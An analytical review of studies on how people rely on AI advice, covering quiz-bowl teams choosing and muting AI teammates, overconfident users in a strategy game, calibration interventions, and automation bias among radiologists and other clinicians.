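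The researchers tested a selector, a program that chose which explanations to show each player on each question and learned from the results. One option was "autopilot", a signal that told the player to buzz or to wait. The researchers scored people who had no opponent by giving each correct answer a value based on its chance of beating an opponent. A correct answer was worth 0.3 halfway through a question and 0.05 at the end.

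The selector gave the best results of any arrangement in which a human played with the computer. Experts using it scored higher than the computer did alone. Explanations raised crowdworkers using the selector to about the computer's level, but these crowdworkers scored only slightly better than those who saw every explanation.

These results also complicate the idea that novices trust AI too much. Crowdworkers who saw only the autopilot signal scored lower than the computer would have alone. They would have done better by always following the signal, so they relied on it too little. Experts with the same signal also scored below the computer. The crowdworker results are rough, though, because there were only 20 crowdworkers across five conditions, an average of four in each.

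For experts, the selector at first chose the list of alternative guesses most often. After about 60 questions, it chose highlights most often, followed by evidence and then the list, which matches the experts' ranking in 2019. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that the players needed time to get used to the other explanations. The selector was also learning during this time, so the change can't be attributed only to the players' experience with the tool.

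The researchers wanted a selector that learned from both groups together, but they found Quizbowl too hard for crowdworkers without help, and playing against experts would have made it harder. Having crowdworkers play against experts may therefore not be a workable way to remove the confound of competition in this game.

### Learning which AI to trust

Users increasingly have several AI systems to choose from, and have to learn how good each one is. *AI, Take the Wheel* describes two tournaments in which players had to do the same, held on 14 and 21 June 2025 according to QANTA's *2025 Competition Results*. Nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, played 24 games with 16 AI agents. The agents used language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and answered between 30 and 80 percent of the questions correctly.

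Teams drafted two AI teammates at a time, knowing them only by nicknames such as Magicarp. In the first part of each cycle, any human or AI could buzz in. A team that answered correctly then got a three-part bonus question. For each part, the humans agreed on an answer, saw both AIs' answers with confidence scores and written explanations, and then gave a final answer. This design records what the humans would have answered without help, which the 2019 study could not do.

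The teams learned something about the AIs from watching them play. At the in-person tournament, ranking the AIs by how highly teams valued them gave a correlation of 0.76 with ranking them by points earned, where 1 would be a perfect match. Online, the correlation was 0.57, which was not statistically significant with only eight AIs. Players at the in-person event talked to each other more about the AIs, so teams there could also learn from other teams' experience.

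Teams also got better at picking the right AI teammate when the two disagreed. Their success rate rose from 27.1 percent to 75.0 percent over the rounds. The researchers argue that teams must have learned to tell good answers from bad, because a team that deferred blindly would have stayed near 50 percent.

Several other things could have contributed to this large rise. Each round had its own theme, such as music or spatial reasoning, so the later questions may have suited the players or the AIs better. Some weaker teams dropped out before the playoffs. The starting figure was also well below what a coin toss would give, so the rise may partly reflect recovery from an unusually bad first round. The paper also reports that teams without the right answer picked the right AI in 83.3 percent of cases overall. That is higher than both the starting and final figures, so the two measures probably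 cover different sets of cases.

Teams also didn't often refer to an AI's track record when they chose. One researcher, an experienced trivia player, watched the video recordings and coded the reasons teams gave for revising an answer. The table covers the 307 revisions that didn't simply follow an answer both AIs shared, and leaves out cases where nobody had the right answer to begin with.

| Basis for the choice | Share of choices | Final answer right |
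|---|---|---|
| Players' own knowledge | 75.2% | 90.9% |
| AI's explanation | 9.8% | 83.3% |
| Apparently random | 7.2% | 50.0% |
| AI's reputation | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| AI's confidence score | 3.6% | 54.5% |

Reputation accounts for only about 13 of these choices. Players may have considered an AI's record without mentioning it, but it seems more likely that they judged most answers on their content. If so, the improvement came partly from applying domain expertise more effectively and partly from learning about particular AIs. Novices could not judge the content, so they would have to depend much more on reputation.

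The last row of the table also warrants caution. The researchers conclude that confidence scores were little better than chance for choosing between AIs, but 3.6 percent of 307 is only about 11 choices. Still, a confidence score of 90 percent does not necessarily indicate the same accuracy in different systems. Li and Steyvers's participants had to learn how to interpret only one AI's confidence, while a quiz team had to learn this for several.

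### When to mute an AI teammate

Before a buzzer question, a team could mute an AI for the rest of the game. A muted AI no longer buzzed, but its answers to the bonus questions still appeared. One team muted an AI after it interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence, when the correct answer was Christ.

Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting their AIs than the researchers estimate they would have earned by leaving them active. Together these teams achieved 79 percent of the gain available to an ideal team that knew every question and every AI answer in advance. But compared with that ideal, 73 percent of muting decisions came too late, 18 percent too early and 9 percent at the best moment.

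A team that learns well may still mute a poor AI late, because it has to see some mistakes first, whereas the ideal team could mute the AI before its first mistake. Suppose a team expects an AI to be right 70 percent of the time and follows the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3. After three wrong buzzes in a row, its estimate falls to 49, then 34, then 24 percent. Only the third error brings the estimate below one in three, the accuracy below which the AI's buzzes lose points on average. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would take eight errors in a row for the estimate to fall below one in three.

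Teams also had a reason to wait before muting an AI, because a muted AI could not show better performance at the buzzer until the next game. A fairer test would compare each team with an ideal learner who had seen only what the team had seen.

The paper reports that mutes came 3.4 questions too early on average, which looks like a mistake. The early mutes came 9.8 questions too early but made up only 18 percent of the total, so the overall average could be at most 1.8 questions early. If the average mute was actually 3.4 questions late, the late ones were about 7 questions late on average. That would fit the paper's conclusion that teams more often muted too late, but erred by more when they muted too early.

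### How often the teams trusted the wrong party

On the bonus questions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time and their final answers 81.7 percent. Picking one of their two AIs at random would have been right 59.4 percent of the time. Someone who always knew which AI to pick would have reached only 77.6 percent, so the players contributed knowledge that the AIs lacked.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, there were 998 cases in which a team's first answer was wrong and at least one AI had produced the right one. Teams under-relied on the AI in 3.9 percent of these (about 39) by keeping their first answer. In another 666 cases the team's first answer was right, and teams over-relied on the AI in 1.7 percent of them (about 11) by switching.

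The two denominators add up to 1,664, but there were only 1,440 bonus decisions. A first answer can't be both right and wrong, so no decision should be counted in both. The paper does not explain the difference, so the rates are best treated as approximate. They also don't count a team as under-relying if it switched from its own wrong answer to one AI's wrong answer, even when the other AI was right.

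The rates differ greatly between situations, which the overall figures don't show. The first four rows of the table split the same 998 cases in two ways, by the team's confidence and by what the AIs had answered.

| First answer | Situation | Cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Team confident | 178 | 16.9% |
| Wrong | Team unsure | 820 | 1.1% |
| Wrong | One AI agreed with the team | 31 | 64.5% |
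| Wrong | Neither AI agreed with the team | 967 | 2.0% |
| Right | At least one AI agreed with the team | 604 | 0.5% |
| Right | Neither AI agreed with the team | 62 | 12.9% |

Under-reliance was rare mainly because the teams usually knew that they didn't know the answer. When they were confident and wrong, they kept their answer about one time in six. The dermatologists discussed in the first section switched much less often, only one time in ten. Diagnosis and trivia differ in many ways, including that a trivia player may have no answer to defend.

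About half of the under-reliance errors came from the 31 cases in which one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one. The players seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation, a risk when people judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them. Having a second AI didn't prevent these errors, because the team could side with whichever one agreed with it.

The overall over-reliance rate is low for a similar reason. In 604 of the 666 cases, at least one AI supported the team's correct answer. When neither AI did, teams abandoned the correct answer about one time in eight. QANTA reports that on one question about capital cities, teams that had discussed the correct answer, Luxembourg City, moved towards the AIs' suggestions of Bonn and Brussels.

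Carroll says the research shows that people trust themselves too little. The published rates suggest the opposite for these players, who stuck with a wrong answer more often than they abandoned a right one. But the two errors need not matter equally, and Jordan Boyd-Graber, who led the work, considers abandoning a right answer worse.

### Are stronger players better at using AI?

*AI, Take the Wheel* gives conflicting answers about whether expertise helps people use AI well. According to the main text, a team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI. Teams of middling ability had the best balance between under-reliance and over-reliance, while some strong teams relied on AI too little and some weak teams relied on it too much. The introduction adds that strong teams were especially likely to keep a wrong answer when an AI agreed with it. But according to an appendix,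 high-skill players were better calibrated than low-skill players, with a "gap" of 8 percent compared with 22 percent.

The appendix doesn't define the gap or explain how the researchers divided the players. The gap may measure how well players' confidence in their own answers matched their accuracy, which is a different skill from knowing when to accept advice. A strong player could judge their own knowledge well on average and still be slow to abandon the occasional wrong answer. The main text also compares teams while the appendix compares players, so a good player on a badly coordinated team would count differently in each.

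Both statements could therefore be true, but the paper does not show that they are. The claim in the main text at least comes with results for individual teams, but nine teams are too few to rule out a relationship, since a correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant. The appendix figures are too poorly defined to be evidence that expertise improves calibration.

The comparison is between stronger and weaker experts. The players averaged 3.2 years of competitive experience, and several had appeared on national game shows. No novices took part, so the tournaments can't show whether novices would have taken longer to learn which AI to trust, or whether explanations would have helped them catch up.

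### What makes an explanation convincing

The AIs' written explanations varied a great deal because different people had built the AIs. The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation, such as its length and whether it contained quotation marks. They then tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right and which explanation players chose when given two.

| Feature of the explanation | What it predicted | How often the prediction was right |
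|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the question | AI's answer was correct | 76% |
| Use of specific clues as evidence | AI's answer was correct | 74% |
| Coherent reasoning | AI's answer was correct | 72% |
| Quotation marks | Players chose it | 70% |
| Similarity in meaning to the question | Players chose it | 66% |
| Words shared with the question | Players chose it | 63% |

The features that predicted the players' choices were weak signs of a correct answer. Only the use of specific clues was among the best predictors of both the players' choices and correct answers. In one game, Magicarp agreed with the players' answer with 95 percent confidence, while another AI gave a different answer with 80 percent confidence. The players read both explanations, preferred the second because it cited the text of the question, and correctly switched to that AI's answer.

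Two things complicate this comparison. GPT-4o, a language model, rated the explanations for understanding, evidence and coherence. If it knew the answer to a question, it could have given higher ratings to explanations that reached that answer, and the players did not have these ratings. The percentages also have different baselines. The AIs were right about 59 percent of the time, so always predicting "correct" would score 59 percent, whereas guessing which of two explanations the players chose would score 50. Quotation marks improve on their baseline by slightly more than the rating for understanding does.

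The researchers also report that players abandoned wrong answers 12 percent more often when an explanation cited specific clues. They did not randomise the explanations, so the AIs may have cited clues more often on questions where the right answer was easy to recognise.

Players who looked for shared words may have been using a rule that once worked. The 2019 computer found its answers by matching words, so the overlap between the question and the evidence showed why it chose an answer, and highlighting that overlap helped experts more than anything else. A language model can quote the question as fluently in support of a wrong answer as for a right one, so experience with older quiz systems could make a player worse at judging newer ones.

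## A strategy game and users who overrate their skill

The experienced quiz players usually knew when they didn't know an answer. Other users overrate their skill, and their behaviour can look like an expert's. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (2019), Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues had 529 people play a repeated decision game with an AI assistant. They separately measured how familiar people said they were with such games and how well they understood this one.

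### Hotdogs, lobster and a shared bill

In the Diner's Dilemma, three people eat out together many times and split each bill equally. Each diner orders either a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster. The table shows one diner's points for a single meal. The points reflect both quality and cost.

| What the other two order | Points for a hotdog | Points for lobster |
|---|---|---|
| Two hotdogs | 20.00 | 24.00 |
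| One of each | 12.00 | 17.14 |
| Two lobsters | 8.57 | 13.33 |

In a single meal, a diner earns more by ordering lobster, whatever the other two order. But if all three order lobster, each gets 13.33 points, compared with 20 if they all order hotdogs. Over many meals, the best order depends on how the other two react.

In this experiment, the other two players were computer programs that tended to copy the participant's last order. Sometimes they answered a hotdog with a lobster (betrayal) or a lobster with a hotdog (forgiveness). Suppose each program independently answers a hotdog with a hotdog 80 percent of the time and never forgives a lobster. Always ordering hotdogs then earns about 17 points per meal, and always ordering lobster earns 13.3. If the programs instead forgive half of all lobsters, always ordering lobster earns 17.9 and becomes the better choice. Participants played three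 games of 55 to 60 rounds, and the programs' behavior changed between games.

The assistant, called the Dining Guru, estimated these habits and recommended the dish with the higher expected score. Participants saw its recommendation only if they moved the mouse over it. About half also got an explanation, which was a bar chart of the expected points for each dish. For some participants the Guru worked automatically, while others first had to enter their own estimates of the programs' habits. In some versions, the researchers also added errors of up to 25 or 50 percentage points to the estimates.

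The error-free version of the Guru picked the best dish 78 percent of the time, and the worst version did so 60 percent of the time. Participants picked it 59 percent of the time, so on average they would have done at least as well by following even the worst version.

### Who took the advice

Before the game, participants rated their agreement with three statements, such as "I am familiar with abstract trust games." After the training, they took an 11-question test, which included a question about what to order if the other diners copied half of all hotdog orders and half of all lobster orders.

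People who claimed more familiarity tended to score lower on the test (a correlation of −0.30). They also reported more trust in the Guru but followed its advice less. A rise of one standard deviation in claimed familiarity went with 0.24 standard deviations more trust and 0.29 less advice-taking. Test scores had no direct link to trust or advice-taking. But people who understood the game kept better track of the other diners' habits, and those who kept track followed the Guru slightly more.

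Participants followed the Guru in 33 percent of rounds on average. Someone who looked at every recommendation and then chose at random would have matched about half of them, so many participants probably didn't look. People who claimed more familiarity also consulted the Guru less often. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether confident users seek advice than of how they judge it.

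Schaffer and colleagues suggest that these users may have reported trust out of politeness, or may have thought the Guru was good but they were better. Another possible explanation is that some people agree with most statements on a questionnaire. Someone who clicks through quickly might claim both familiarity and trust, do badly on the test and rarely consult the Guru. The researchers removed people who gave the same answer to every question, but milder cases could remain.

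Explanations did not increase advice-taking overall. Among the quarter of participants who claimed the least familiarity, explanations raised advice-taking from about 30 to 40 percent of rounds. Among the quarter who claimed the most, explanations had no clear effect on advice-taking, but participants who saw them tracked the other diners less accurately. Schaffer and colleagues conclude that explanations sway only people who report very low familiarity. This conclusion may be too strong, because the effect was significant in only one quarter and the effects in the four quarters may not differ reliably from each other.

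### Believed and measured expertise

Believed expertise is how good people think they are at a task, and measured expertise is how well they do. Suppose an AI system is right 80 percent of the time on two-choice questions, and two users each believe they are right 90 percent of the time. The first user is correct about this, but the second is right only 60 percent of the time. Because both think they are more accurate than the AI, they will be equally ready to reject its advice when it disagrees with them. If they and the AI make mistakes independently, the first user will be right in 69 percent of the disagreements and the second in 27 percent.

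Users who overrate their skill also misjudge the AI when they infer its accuracy from how often it agrees with them. The first user will agree with the AI 74 percent of the time and the second 56 percent. If both assume they are right 90 percent of the time, the first will correctly infer that the AI is right 80 percent of the time, but the second will estimate about 58 percent.

### A tutorial on one's own mistakes

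*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether a tutorial could correct people's view of their own skill. The 249 participants answered two batches of six hard logic questions with four options each. After answering each question, they saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right on four questions in each batch. After each batch, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right. The table groups them by whether their estimate for the first batch was too high, accurate or too low.

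| First batch | Too high | Accurate | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 45% | 61% | 72% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 32% | 53% | 50% |
| Switched when wrong and the AI was right | 27% | 58% | 65% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 27% | 41% | 67% |

People who overestimated themselves made the least use of good advice, but they were no better at resisting bad advice. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. The figures in the last row are rough because each batch included only two pieces of bad advice.

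The way He and colleagues formed the groups could also produce part of this pattern. Participants estimated their score after seeing the advice, so someone who rejected good advice got a lower score and was more likely to count as an overestimator. Rejecting advice may therefore be a cause of the overestimate as well as a result of it.

Between the batches, half of the participants took the tutorial, which gave them the right answers to four questions and explained why any wrong choice was wrong. Among those whose first estimate had been off, the average error fell from 1.67 to 1.14 questions. Overestimators' accuracy rose from 46 to 51 percent, which was not a significant change, while underestimators' fell from 73 to 55 percent. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have led underestimators to think they were better than the AI.

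Luck could produce much the same result. Suppose everyone had a 60 percent chance of getting each question right and always estimated that they got four out of six. In the first batch, 46 percent would score three or lower and look like overestimators, with an average accuracy of 42 percent. Another 23 percent would score five or six and look like underestimators, with an average accuracy of 87 percent. In the next batch, both groups would average 60 percent, even without a tutorial.

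A fairer test is to compare people who took the tutorial with people who did not, and this showed no significant difference in accuracy or reliance in the second batch. He and colleagues think that the benefits for some participants and the harm to others cancelled out. That is possible, but showing it would require comparing overestimators who took the tutorial with overestimators who did not, and doing the same for underestimators.

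Half of the participants also saw explanations, which highlighted the five passages that had most influenced the AI. The explanations did not significantly change accuracy or reliance, even among overestimators.

### Calibrating confidence in each answer

A person can estimate their total score correctly and still be confident in answers that are wrong. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, therefore looked at confidence in individual answers. In three experiments, participants read short profiles and predicted whether the person in each profile earned more than $50,000 a year.

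The researchers grouped each participant's predictions by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Someone who is 90 percent confident in ten answers and gets seven right has a gap of 20 points. In the first experiment, with 94 people, those with larger average gaps rejected more good advice (a correlation of 0.40) and followed more bad advice (0.34).

The second experiment compared three ways of reducing the gap, with 241 people who worked without AI. One group had to think of reasons why their prediction might be wrong, a second placed small bets on their predictions, a third practised on 20 cases with feedback on their answers and confidence, and a fourth got no help. Thinking of reasons and getting feedback improved calibration, but betting did not. The people without help had the worst calibration, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate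 than the two improved groups rated theirs.

In the third experiment, 57 people got the feedback session and 60 did not. All of them then judged 20 cases with an AI that was right 75 percent of the time and displayed its confidence. The feedback group rejected good advice less often and had higher final accuracy, but did not follow bad advice less often. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose whichever answer had the higher confidence, their own or the AI's. This reduced errors when the AI's confidence was a good guide and increased them when it was misleading.

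The improvement is hard to credit to calibration alone, because the feedback session also gave people practice at the task. Before seeing the AI's advice, the feedback group was already right 78 percent of the time, more often than either the other group or the AI. People who start with more right answers have fewer chances to reject good advice. In cases where the person and the AI first disagreed, the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

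### Does using AI make people overrate themselves?

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research linking heavy AI use to poorer judgement of one's own performance, especially in novices. The most detailed experimental evidence is more mixed. It comes from *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Computers in Human Behavior*.

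In the first of two studies, 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. They had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per question. On average, they got 13.0 right, compared with 9.5 for people without AI in an earlier study, but thought they had got 16.5. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones, so it was a poor guide to which answers to check.

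They also overrated the AI. Before the test, they expected ChatGPT to solve 16.5 of the 20 questions by itself. After answering all 20 without learning whether their answers were correct, they raised their estimate to 17.7, further from its actual average of 13.7.

The second study had 452 participants and promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment. It also included a group without AI.

| Second study | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
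|---|---|---|
| Estimated score out of 20 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Actual score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |

In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people without AI overestimated their scores as much as people with it, although the paper presents overestimation as an effect of AI. AI raised both scores and estimates. The study used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Someone who copied answers from a much stronger one might be right to expect 17 out of 20, or might even score higher.

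The evidence that AI literacy makes people overconfident is also weak. In the first study, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation. The parts of the literacy questionnaire on evaluating AI critically and using it in practice had no significant link to overestimation. The questionnaire also measured believed expertise, since people rated their own knowledge, and those who overrate their knowledge of AI may overrate their test scores as well. Fernandes and colleagues did not give the questionnaire to the group without AI, so they could not check whether the link appears there too.

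AI may do more to distort people's view of their unaided ability. Fernandes and colleagues cite an experiment in which students did 48 percent better at maths with ChatGPT but later did 17 percent worse than a control group in exams. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that students who had practised with unrestricted AI access did not recognise their later decline in an unaided exam. Software developers have also misjudged how much time AI saves them. A person who mistakes the AI's skill for their own could become too willing to overrule it.

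### Do explanations ever work on confident users?

The Schaffer and He studies each tested one kind of explanation, so they don't show that every kind fails with overconfident users. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that an explanation's format matters. Its participants made a choice, saw an AI suggestion and could then switch. With written explanations, people who reported experience with AI switched to 51.1 percent of correct suggestions and 36.9 percent of wrong ones, while those without it switched to 73.3 percent of wrong ones. But with bar charts, the format the Dining Guru used, the experienced users switched to 59.0 percent of wrong suggestions.

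This is some evidence that explanations can be useful to people who consider themselves knowledgeable. But experience with AI is experience with the tool rather than the task, and the people who reported it may not have been overconfident about the task.

Explanations can also add to overconfidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8 percent of the time after seeing an AI's prediction and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81.

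Another approach is to show explanations only to users who seem to need them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations when a user's trust is low, so that the user rejects good advice less often. But a system that looked for low trust would miss many users who overrate their skill. In the Diner's Dilemma, people who claimed the most familiarity reported more trust in the Guru than others, and among the logic participants, overestimators trusted the AI about as much as everyone else. The system would identify these users more directly if it asked for an answer and a confidence rating before showing the advice, and later checked both against the outcome.

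## Mammograms, wrong advice and years of experience

Studies of doctors usually measure expertise by years in practice rather than self-rated skill. Many of them look at automation bias, the tendency to favour a suggestion because it comes from an automated system. Researchers measure this bias by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each one, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

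The table combines the results with details of the three groups from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) and Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| | Least experienced | Moderately experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Average experience | 2.8 years | 5.4 years | 15.2 years |
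| Average time reading mammograms | 5 months | 13 months | 130 months |
| Accuracy with right advice | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |

Wrong advice made every group less accurate, but the most experienced radiologists were still more than twice as accurate as the least experienced. The most experienced group had only five people, but their scores were close together, and the true average accuracy for readers like them is probably between 34 and 57 percent. The other two groups differed by only eight months of mammography experience, so the main contrast is between near-beginners and veterans.

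The least experienced group chose a different category from the AI's on about a fifth of the mammograms where its advice was right. If the accuracy figures describe the 40 main cases, this group was right on 62 percent of them, the middle group on 64 percent and the veterans on 71 percent. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right on 70 percent.

Beginners were also more likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, which can lead to unnecessary tests for healthy women. The three groups averaged 4.0, 2.4 and 1.2 on the researchers' bias score for these cases.

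### What ten correct suggestions may have taught

Someone who starts with no view of a system and sees it succeed ten times in a row can reasonably expect it to be right about 92 percent of the time. The delta rule gives a similar answer: a reader who starts out expecting the AI to be right 70 percent of the time, with a learning rate of 0.1, expects 90 percent after ten successes. In the 40 cases that followed, the AI was right only 70 percent of the time.

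The opening run of ten suggestions may have affected veterans and beginners differently. Veterans could check the suggestions and find good evidence that the system worked, while beginners might have had little more than an impression that the suggestions looked reasonable. The veterans may then have lost trust as errors appeared, like the experienced participants in the insect study. But every radiologist had the same kind of opening run, so the experiment can't show how much it mattered.

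RSNA reports that both inexperienced and experienced readers spent less time on each mammogram as the session went on. They may have come to trust the AI and checked less, or they may just have got used to the software.

Readers would have learned little about the AI's faults from their own answers. If every wrong answer on the 12 misleading cases repeated the AI's suggestion, the least experienced group agreed with the AI on 80 percent of the 40 cases and the veterans on 74 percent. Readers in both groups who judged the AI by how often it agreed with them would have formed similar views of it.

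The radiologists may have differed more in how they saw their own skill. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the least experienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a median of 2. A radiologist with those beliefs has good reason to defer to the AI when they disagree, whatever their learning rate.

### Resistance or skill?

Dratsch and colleagues did not have the radiologists read the mammograms without AI. The veterans may have resisted wrong advice better, or they may have known more of the right answers to begin with. The following formula separates the two:

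accuracy with wrong advice = b(1 − m) + (1 − b)r

Here b is the share of cases a reader would get right alone, m is the share of those right answers the reader gives up after seeing wrong advice, and r is the share of wrong answers the reader corrects despite it. Suppose r is zero and two hypothetical readers both give up 44 percent of their right answers. One would be right 35 percent of the time alone and the other 80 percent. Although they are equally easy to mislead, they will score 20 and 45 percent with wrong advice, almost exactly the scores of the least and most experienced radiologists.

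An experiment on ear infections includes the missing baseline, which is how people diagnose without AI advice. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 medical students and primary care doctors in Sweden. Participants had 30 seconds to decide whether each eardrum was normal, acutely infected or had fluid behind it. They then saw the photographs again in a new order, with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities, which favoured the wrong diagnosis for three of the photographs.

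The first two rows of the table cover those three photographs. The last two rows are calculated from ratios in the paper and are approximate.

| | Students | Up to 5 years | 6–10 years | 11 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before wrong advice | 35% | 40% | 42% | 56% |
| Accuracy after wrong advice | 17% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | 58% | 55% | 52% | 47% |
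| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 48% | 50% | 57% | 60% |

The most experienced doctors were 21 points more accurate than the students before the wrong advice and 19 points more accurate after it, so the advice hardly changed the gap. Someone who saw only the accuracy after the advice could easily mistake the doctors' greater skill for greater resistance to wrong advice.

The most experienced doctors' accuracy on the three photographs fell by 20 points, the largest drop of any group, yet Hedman and colleagues write that these doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". The statement seems to come from the study's measure of automation bias, which divides the number of right answers people gave up by the number they kept. Across all participants, this was 174 divided by 148, or 1.2. For the most experienced doctors it was 0.9, which means they gave up 47 percent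 of their right answers, but the researchers treat only values above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people.

Some of those changes had nothing to do with the AI. Participants dropped 9 percent of their right answers even when the AI agreed with them, perhaps because they were unsure or had lost concentration. The three photographs with wrong advice were also harder. Without help, participants had diagnosed them correctly 41 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the others, so they were probably less confident in those answers.

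The last row of the table is better evidence that experience helps. The most experienced doctors accepted more of the corrections they needed, and there were enough such cases to make the difference fairly convincing. This result doesn't fit the view that experts ignore good advice. These doctors also resisted wrong advice slightly more, but that difference is less certain because the 34 doctors in the group had only about 57 right answers that wrong advice could have changed.

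A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a clear difference in how well readers with different levels of experience resisted wrong AI advice. Nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. The AI raised false alarms on some of the scans. Without AI, readers at all three experience levels did about equally well on those scans.

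| Scans with a false alarm that readers rated as unremarkable | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The groups judged equally well without the AI, so better unaided judgement can't explain this pattern. However, each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and one unusually cautious or trusting reader could have changed a group's figure substantially. Experience may also help specialists more in rejecting a false alarm, because they can inspect the specific vessel it flags, than in rejecting a wrong diagnosis based on a blurry image of an eardrum.

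### Confidence and changes of mind

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking difference between trainees and trained clinicians. The software in the study underlines sentences matching the criteria for autism in a child's medical notes, then suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians each judged four real cases, two of them with the software.

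When the software was wrong, trainees never made the right decision, while clinicians who had completed their medical training did so 67 percent of the time. When the software was right, trainees made the right decision 69 percent of the time and trained clinicians 56 percent. Leroy and colleagues conclude that training protects people from automation bias but can make them too sceptical of good advice.

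The percentages are based on few decisions. When the advice was wrong, trainees made four decisions and trained clinicians made six, four of which were right. If training made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 8 percent of the time. When the advice was right, the groups differed by only two correct decisions, with 11 and 9 out of 16 each.

In one of the two cases with wrong advice, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child, called River in the study, had autism. The software suggested otherwise. With the software, neither of the two trainees got River's case right, but two of the four trained clinicians did. Without it, three of four trainees got the case right, but neither of the two trained clinicians did. The trained clinicians did better than the trainees with the software and worse without it, so this single case can't support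 a general claim about training.

The confidence ratings cover all 84 decisions and are more informative. On a scale where 1 meant "confident" and 2 "very confident", trained clinicians averaged 1.45 without the software and 1.50 with it. The trainees' average rose from 0.70 to 1.15, although the software did not make them more accurate. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, but it fits inexperienced radiologists' low opinion of their own skill.

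*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner et al., 2020), a much larger study, suggests that confidence matters partly because it determines when people change their minds. Its 302 participants, most of them dermatologists, came from 41 countries. For each image of a skin lesion, they chose among seven diagnoses, saw the probability an AI gave each one, and could then revise their answer. With the AI's help, their accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77.0 percent.

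The least experienced participants changed 26 percent of their diagnoses, while the experts changed 15 percent. Experts gained about 13 points on cases where they lacked confidence and nothing where they were confident. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched 54 percent of the time if they were unsure and 30 percent if they were confident. The least experienced tended to accept the AI's answer even when they were confident in their own.

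The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered. People also answer quickly when an image is easy, so the experts' pattern may partly reflect that nobody needs help with an easy case. Still, switching when unsure is a sensible way to use advice, and experts seem to have done it more than beginners.

Experience didn't protect participants when the AI was bad. In another part of the experiment, Tschandl and colleagues altered the probabilities so that the AI favoured a random wrong diagnosis whenever it had originally been right. A median gain of 9.5 points turned into a loss of 6.3, and people at every level of experience did worse than they had alone. Participants were more willing to switch when the AI gave its own choice a much higher probability than theirs. That habit helps when the AI is good, but here the altered probabilities made wrong answers look certain.

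### When help hurts the strongest readers

In all these studies, experienced people resisted wrong advice at least as well as beginners. An analysis of older software suggests the opposite. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a British study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer. Each person read every mammogram twice, once with computer prompts that marked suspicious areas and once without.

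The researchers ignored years in practice and measured skill directly:

skill = share of cancers recalled − share of healthy cases recalled

"Recalled" means the reader would have called the woman back for more tests. A reader who recalls everyone scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. Without prompts, the 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

The original study had found no overall effect of the prompts, but Povyakalo and colleagues found two opposing effects. With prompts, the 44 weaker readers recalled an average of about 0.7 more of the 45 easier cancers (1.6 percentage points), while the six strongest readers recalled an average of about two fewer of the 15 harder cancers (14.5 points).

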